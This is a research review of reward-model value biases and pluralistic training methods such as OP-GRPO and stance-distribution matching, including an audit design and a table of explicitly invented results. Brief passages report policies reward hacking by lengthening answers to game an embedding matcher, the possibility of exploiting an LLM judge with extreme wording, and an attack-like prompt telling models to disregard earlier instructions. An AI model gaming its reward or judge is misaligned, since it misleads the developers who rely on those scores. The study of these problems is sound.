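Reward models prefer some values to others, and some of these preferences come from their base language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models based on Llama or on Gemma, Google's family of open models. They recorded how each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The differences were medium-sized, around 0.4 standard deviations.

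The preference data do not explain this result. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the word probabilities of the pretrained models.

The blogger has to weigh career success against readers' trust, so a bias of this kind could plausibly change how much an answer's quality score drops when it disagrees with the usual conclusion. Chen and colleagues' quality scores, for example, came from a Llama-based reward model. But preferences among single words may not carry over to full answers, where the quality of the argument also affects the score.

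Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied opinions more directly, using seven reward models to score the answer options to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores into shares that add up to 1 and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that adding instructions to the prompt could correct these biases.

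Even a reward model that reflects a divided public can train a one-sided policy, because training can amplify the majority view, as Slocum and colleagues describe.

Someone counting diversity only among good moral answers could repeat the count with reward models built on different base models. If a stance passes the quality threshold under one reward model and fails under another, the count partly reflects the choice of reward model. Agreement between them is weaker evidence of neutrality, because Elle found that reward models from different developers can share the same leanings. People who hold the less favoured position could help by judging whether the rejected answers argue for it badly or were marked down only for taking that position.

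## Can the reward be attached to the stance itself?

A developer who wants to reward new positions can specify those positions in the reward. The developer must then decide where the variety should appear, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026) summarises three possible goals from earlier work. Under Overton pluralism, an answer presents a range of reasonable responses. Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers reflect how values are spread in a population. Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked.

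For the fashion blogger, an Overton answer would set out the cases for honesty and for praise. A distributional model would recommend praise to some share of the people who ask. A steerable model would argue well for praise when asked to. Two recent training methods are designed for the Overton and distributional goals, and the evidence on steerability is relevant to both.

### Rewarding several perspectives in one answer

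Fu, Son and Bogunovic describe OP-GRPO in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. The model first lists perspectives, naming and explaining each in a sentence, and then summarises them in ordinary prose. The reward depends mainly on how many reference perspectives for the same situation appear in the list.

The references come from ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope*. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations written by people, producing about 218,000 items. In a 10% sample, all three annotators approved 91% of the items. Annotators suggested a missing item only 0.35% of the time, but approving a list is easier than noticing what it lacks. Fu and colleagues call these items human perspectives, although GPT-4 wrote them and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues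 removed near-duplicates, and where that left a situation with three or four perspectives, they had another model write more and people check them.

OP-GRPO uses a small sentence-embedding model to compare a model's list with the references. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding model on 15,328 triplets, each containing a perspective, a redundant version of it and a distinct perspective on the same situation.

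Similarity alone would still overcount. If an answer to the blogger lists both "loyalty to readers" and "honesty towards the audience", each may be closest to the same reference about readers' trust. OP-GRPO therefore matches perspectives one to one:

1. It masks words that recur from the prompt, since they make unrelated perspectives look alike.
2. It finds a listed perspective and a reference that are each other's best match, with a similarity of at least 0.70.
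3. It removes both from the pool and repeats until no such pair remains.

Fu and colleagues tested the matcher on paraphrased references, counting a case as correct only if every match was right. The untuned model scored 72.8% without one-to-one matching and 90.9% with it, and fine-tuning raised this to 94.4%. The best language model they tried as a judge scored 81.6%. But the paraphrases weren't written to fool the matcher, so the test does not show how it handles text from a policy that has learned to raise the score, or a perspective that reverses a reference's verdict.

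The reward combines two fractions:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{references matched}}{\text{all references}}, \qquad r_{\text{uniq}} = \frac{\text{distinct perspectives listed}}{\text{all perspectives listed}}$$

Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, in steps of 0.3, and uniqueness up to 0.3. Correct formatting adds up to 0.2.

Training increased coverage. Fu and colleagues measured coverage with a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and averaged its scores over held-out ValuePrism situations. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 out of 100 when the prompt asked for multiple perspectives, and 46.7 after OP-GRPO without such a request. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked for multiple perspectives.

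The gain was smaller on OP-Bench, a set of 60 social and political questions with opinions from real people. OP-Bench groups these people by opinion and scores an answer by the share of groups whose view it represents. The same Qwen model's score rose from 0.326 to 0.359, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Fu and colleagues changed the judge's question for this test. The original question was whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view. The new one is only whether the response contains a clear perspective that matches their view, so an answer can pass by mentioning that view among ten others.

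*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites earlier work on this kind of coverage, in which models that represented more viewpoints tended to be somewhat less politically neutral. This is a reason to keep the two questions separate, since a cautious answer that offends nobody may leave many people unrepresented.

### What the uniqueness term does

Fu and colleagues varied the weight of uniqueness relative to coverage for the 3-billion-parameter model. The results below are for situations with five and ten reference perspectives.

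| Coverage weight : uniqueness weight | Uniqueness, five | Coverage score, five | Uniqueness, ten | Coverage score, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 91.4 | 53.9 | 89.8 | 42.1 |
| 5:1 (chosen) | 97.7 | 54.6 | 98.0 | 42.3 |
| 3:1 | 98.5 | 48.8 | 98.7 | 37.1 |
| 1:1 | 99.0 | 43.7 | 99.2 | 32.0 |

Moving from 5:1 to 1:1 raised uniqueness by 1.3 points but lowered coverage by 10.9 points in the five-perspective case. One reason may be that the formula gives an answer with a single perspective a uniqueness of 1, so a policy under strong pressure to avoid repetition can list fewer perspectives.

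Without the uniqueness term, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, whereas with it their length levelled off. Fu and colleagues call the growth reward hacking, because extra text gives the matcher more chances to match a reference. The longer answers scored slightly lower on coverage, at 53.9 compared with 54.6.

The reward's uniqueness term penalises repetition, but no term penalises a distinct perspective that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of an answer's perspectives that people support. If an answer lists twenty perspectives and five match all five references, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 25%. OP-GRPO would give that answer the full coverage reward, and also the full uniqueness reward if all twenty differed.

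### Ten perspectives and two verdicts

A perspective in OP-GRPO is a consideration, such as autonomy or the duty to obey the law, and many considerations can support the same verdict. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a trained model lists ten perspectives on playing video games at work when there is nothing to do. Seven favour playing, including happiness, autonomy, the right to leisure and the duty to care for oneself, and three count against it. The list has an entropy of 3.32 bits if each perspective is counted separately, but 0.88 bits if the perspectives are grouped by the side they support.

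Another answer concerns stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. By the same count, six of its thirteen perspectives favour the theft and seven oppose it. Both answers present two sides, which is better than presenting only one. But neither summary includes a recommendation, so we can't tell from these answers whether the model would give different people different advice. OP-GRPO never compares one answer's conclusion with another's, so a model could earn the full reward by giving the same ten perspectives and the same final advice every time.

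An answer can also have high coverage and still leave out an entire side. Sorensen and colleagues trained a model on ValuePrism and published the considerations it listed for driving at the maximum speed of the road. Six of the eight oppose the action, one could go either way, and only efficiency supports it. If these were the references, an answer could leave out efficiency, match the other seven and reach 87.5% coverage. OP-GRPO gives the maximum reward for coverage from 80%, so including the only argument in favour would not raise the reward.

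A developer could correct this using ValuePrism's labels, which mark whether each item supports the action, opposes it or depends on the context. All three annotators accepted 87% of the labels in the sample. A modified reward could calculate coverage separately for supporting and opposing items and use the lower score. In the driving example, omitting efficiency would reduce that reward to zero. The policy could still give the unpopular side one weak sentence, so a judge would also have to assess whether each side gets a serious argument.

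### Setting a target mix of stances

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, rewards the mix of stances across answers. The developer chooses a target $q$, such as 80% honest reviews and 20% positive ones. Let $p^\pi$ be the mix that policy $\pi$ produces for a question. Training should then solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p^\pi\,\|\,q) \le \varepsilon$$

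The objective to maximise is the usual one, but the mix of stances must stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target.

Dierking and colleagues prove two theorems about the best policy, assuming that each answer takes exactly one stance. One says that the constraint changes only how often each stance appears. Among the answers that advise praise, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary training would have set them, so the best-argued cases for praise remain the most likely. The other says where the frequencies end up. The share of each stance is a compromise between its share under ordinary training, $p_{\text{RL}}$, and its target:

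$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RL}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

Here a smaller $\eta$ means a stricter constraint. In the running example, positive reviews made up 0.67% of the answers with a quality gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 50$. With a target of 20%, their share rises to 3.9% at $\eta = 50$ and 18.9% at $\eta = 1$. Meeting the target exactly would lower average quality by about 0.02.

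The constraint also protects a stance as the penalty for leaving the base model weakens. In this example, with $\eta$ fixed at 1, positive reviews would never fall below about 18%, however large $\beta$ became. At $\eta = 50$ the minimum is only 0.17%, so the constraint offers little protection unless it is strict.

The constraint's most useful property for the problem of rewording is that it doesn't reward paraphrases. If a policy splits one answer into ten versions with the same stance and quality, and their total probability stays the same, the mix of stances does not change. This removes the incentive to reword that embedding rewards create, but only if every stance is assigned correctly.

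### The seven-point judge and the preliminary test

An LLM judge scores each answer's stance on a seven-point scale between two opposing positions, such as deference to hierarchy and equal standing. A score of 1 means the answer wholly takes one position, 7 means it wholly takes the other, and 4 means it is balanced or neutral. The instructions tell the judge to rate the position and ignore the quality of the writing. If an answer describes both sides and then commits to one, the judge scores the commitment. This rule would have exposed the agreement among the six blogger answers that Zhang and colleagues printed.

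Training tracks roughly the last 256 scores. At the researchers' constraint strength, an answer with score $s$ receives an extra reward of $\log q(s) - \log \hat p(s)$, where $q(s)$ is the target share of that score and $\hat p(s)$ is its recent share. If a score should make up 17% of answers but has made up only 5%, the next answer with that score gains about 1.2. If a score should make up 8% but has made up 40%, the next answer with that score loses about 1.6. The judge also flags empty, incoherent and evasive answers, which receive a fixed penalty.

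The preliminary test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and open-ended questions about everyday decisions that involve cultural values. In each of two runs, a reward model favoured one side of a value scale, and the target applied to a different scale.

| Rewarded side | Its share of choices, early or before → after | Scale with a target | KL divergence from target, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
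| Competitive achievement | 43% → 97% | Hierarchy or equality | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% → 91% | Individual or group | 1.12 → 0.67 |

In both runs, the answers moved towards the target while the rewarded side became dominant, so the two kinds of training can work together. In the run on individual and group values, most of the gain came from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. The improvement was smaller in this run, and the reward partly conflicted with the target because many of the questions also involved indulgence. That conflict is closer to the blogger's case, where the quality reward itself may favour honesty.

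The same judge supplied the reward and produced the final divergences, so the policy may have learned to exploit it, as happened in Lee and colleagues' mathematics runs. One of the two targets required a quarter of the answers to be at each end of the scale, and a policy might meet it by adding words such as "always" and "never" to mild opinions. Dierking and colleagues say that any better-validated judge could replace theirs and that testing this is a natural next step.

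The two methods also reward different kinds of answers. An OP-GRPO answer that gives weight to both sides and recommends nothing would score 4, or the judge might flag it as evasive. Both targets in the test gave a score of 4 no weight. An answer that does well on one reward could therefore do badly on the other, so a developer can't simply add the two together.

### One fixed stance per question

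Estimating the mix of stances for each question separately would take many samples, so Dierking and colleagues pool the scores over all questions on the same scale. They point out that this leaves a loophole, because a policy can answer every question one-sidedly as long as its answers to different questions favour different sides in the right proportions.

Suppose ten dilemmas set honesty against loyalty, and a model always recommends honesty on five of them, including the blogger's, and loyalty on the other five. Pooled across all ten dilemmas, the answers have an entropy of 1 bit and exactly meet a target of 50% each. But the entropy for each question is zero, so the model never gives any blogger the case for praise.

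Dierking and colleagues defend pooling as arguably the more natural goal, because a separate target for each question would require the model to change its position when someone repeats a request. This is a fair point about broad values, since a model that respects hierarchy in a hospital and questions it in a book club may be showing good judgment. On a single contested dilemma, however, pooling allows the unanimity that the target was meant to prevent. Their theorems also concern separate targets for each question, so they do not describe what pooled training will converge to.

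Separate targets also leave each user's advice to chance. If 20% of answers advise praise, one blogger in five gets that advice and may never learn that others got the opposite. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism cannot succeed across a population if it fails in the individual conversation. Its main concern is models that give in to whatever a user seems to believe, but the argument also applies when chance decides the advice. Advice that names the strongest opposing view would serve the blogger better, as would a model that can argue for that view when asked.

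### Training on one side weakens the other side on request

Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can damage this ability. They asked models to choose between two options according to a stated principle, such as individual autonomy or loyalty to the group. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it chose the matching option under both principles. Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of held-out questions. After three passes through examples that all favoured one side, it was steerable on 0.9%.

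The model had mostly lost the ability to tell which option matched the principle. The researchers tested this by asking it only to identify the matching option, not to adopt the principle. The share of questions it got right for both sides fell from 76% to 11%. Cases where it recognised the right option but chose the other were less common.

The damage to free-form answers was much smaller. When the model was asked for the opposing view, its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 fully adopts the requested view. It still argued for the side it had been told to take, but less firmly. The 0.9% figure therefore overstates the loss for someone who asks for an essay.

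Dierking and colleagues repaired the damaged models by training them further on the recognition task alone, showing them a principle and two options and asking which option fitted. Steerability rose to 95%, and the models still chose their trained side on 90% of questions when given no principle. A developer can apparently keep a default and restore access to the alternative. But the recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts, which may explain part of the recovery. The repaired models also gave more malformed free-form answers, and in one of the twelve runs only 21% of these answers were valid.

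A model's training history can affect how readily it changes its answers, even when its default looks balanced. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, then told them to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models with two training stages, those that were neutral after both changed 58% of the relevant answers, while those that started out partisan and ended up neutral changed only 5% to 7%. The instruction imitates an attack, so resisting it can be good, and a polite request might work better. Still, a balanced mix of answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will respond equally to both sides.

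Liu and colleagues also tried to remove existing preferences. In their main test, further imitation training on a balanced set of answers always restored balance. Preference training needed a clear majority of opposing answers when the initial leaning was strong. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of answers.

Stance-distribution matching could have the same difficulty, because it also learns from the model's own samples. A stance with a 0.67% share appears in only about 5% of groups of eight answers, and training cannot reward an answer that the model never gives. A developer might first teach the model both stances from written examples, then train toward the target distribution to keep them. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether their method preserves steerability.

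### Who sets the target, and for which questions?

The mathematics works for any target split between stances, including a bad one. A developer could copy the split in a survey, give each side an equal share, or guarantee every defensible position a minimum share. If 95% of people would tell the blogger to be honest, 5% of the answers would recommend praise if the developer copied the survey. Equal shares would raise that to 50%, which would badly misrepresent people's views.

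Voting on the target does not settle it either. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* notes that democratic ways of setting targets run into impossibility results like Kenneth Arrow's, which show that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper also describes an alternative in which different stakeholders set their own targets. Steerability would then matter much more, since a group's target is useless if the model can't follow it.

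Commercial incentives are also an obstacle. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that developers could design training to preserve disagreement, but that pressure for consistent, usable products tends to remove it unless institutions explicitly commit to keeping it. Publishing a target would at least give outsiders a commitment they could check.

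Deciding which questions should have a target is a separate step. In the preliminary test, a judge applied the target to questions that people at opposite ends of the value scale would reliably answer differently. Disagreement alone does not justify a target, since people also disagree about vaccines and the shape of the Earth. Each position should also be defensible, meaning that informed people hold it for reasons that survive criticism and that following it would not seriously wrong anyone. The blogger's case for praise may fail this test if it involves hiding a payment from readers. In that case, the target should cover honest review, silence and perhaps disclosed promotion, with no share for deception.

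*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the reference set vary by group when people in different communities accept different positions. This avoids assuming that everyone shares one list, but the developer has to decide which groups to recognize.

### An audit that a developer could run

A developer can check for repeated conclusions without settling all of this, because the check only requires a list of positions to count. The check should start with perhaps 20 dilemmas that are known to divide people, plus a few on which people mostly agree, for comparison. Before seeing any answers, people list the possible stances on each dilemma and add categories for "no recommendation" and "something else".

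The developer then samples 100 answers per dilemma from the model before and after diversity training, each in a new conversation and with the settings users get. With 100 answers, a stance that makes up 3% of the output has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Half the prompts should present the options in reverse order, so that the developer doesn't mistake sensitivity to order for a range of views.

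Two people code a random sample of, say, 200 answers per model without knowing which model wrote each one. They should record which action each answer recommends. This is a narrower question than how broad the answer's views are, which Yao's raters often disagreed about. A held-out judge from a different model family codes all the answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* advises checking such judges against people, particularly on perspectives the judge may not know well.

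People should also read every answer that the judge assigns to a minority stance. If all 100 answers advise honesty and the judge mislabels five of them, the measured entropy is 0.29 bits, but the true entropy is zero. The random sample guards against the opposite mistake, in which the judge counts real dissent as agreement.

The report should give stance entropy, calculated for each question and then averaged, beside a measure of wording such as the share of distinct four-word sequences. The invented results below are for ten dilemmas that set honesty against loyalty.

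| Model | Distinct four-word sequences | Stance entropy, average per question | Stance entropy, pooled | Follows a request for either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before diversity training (75 to 25 on every question) | 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 88% |
| Rewarded for embedding distance (99 to 1 on every question) | 96% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 60% |
| Rewarded for a pooled target (unanimous on every question, five each way) | 91% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 60% |
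| Rewarded for a target on each question (75 to 25 on every question) | 91% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 85% |

The model rewarded for embedding distance looks best on the wording column alone, and the one with the pooled target looks best on the pooled column alone. But both models now almost always take the same stance when asked the same question again. The last column comes from a separate test in which the developer asks for the best case for each side and has people judge whether the answer makes that case.

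For answers that list several views, as OP-GRPO's do, the coders should record both the final recommendation and which positions receive a serious argument. The results should separately list rare positions that people support, because these barely affect entropy. Losing a stance that made up 2% of answers lowers entropy by only 0.14 bits, but people who hold that view would no longer find it in any answer.
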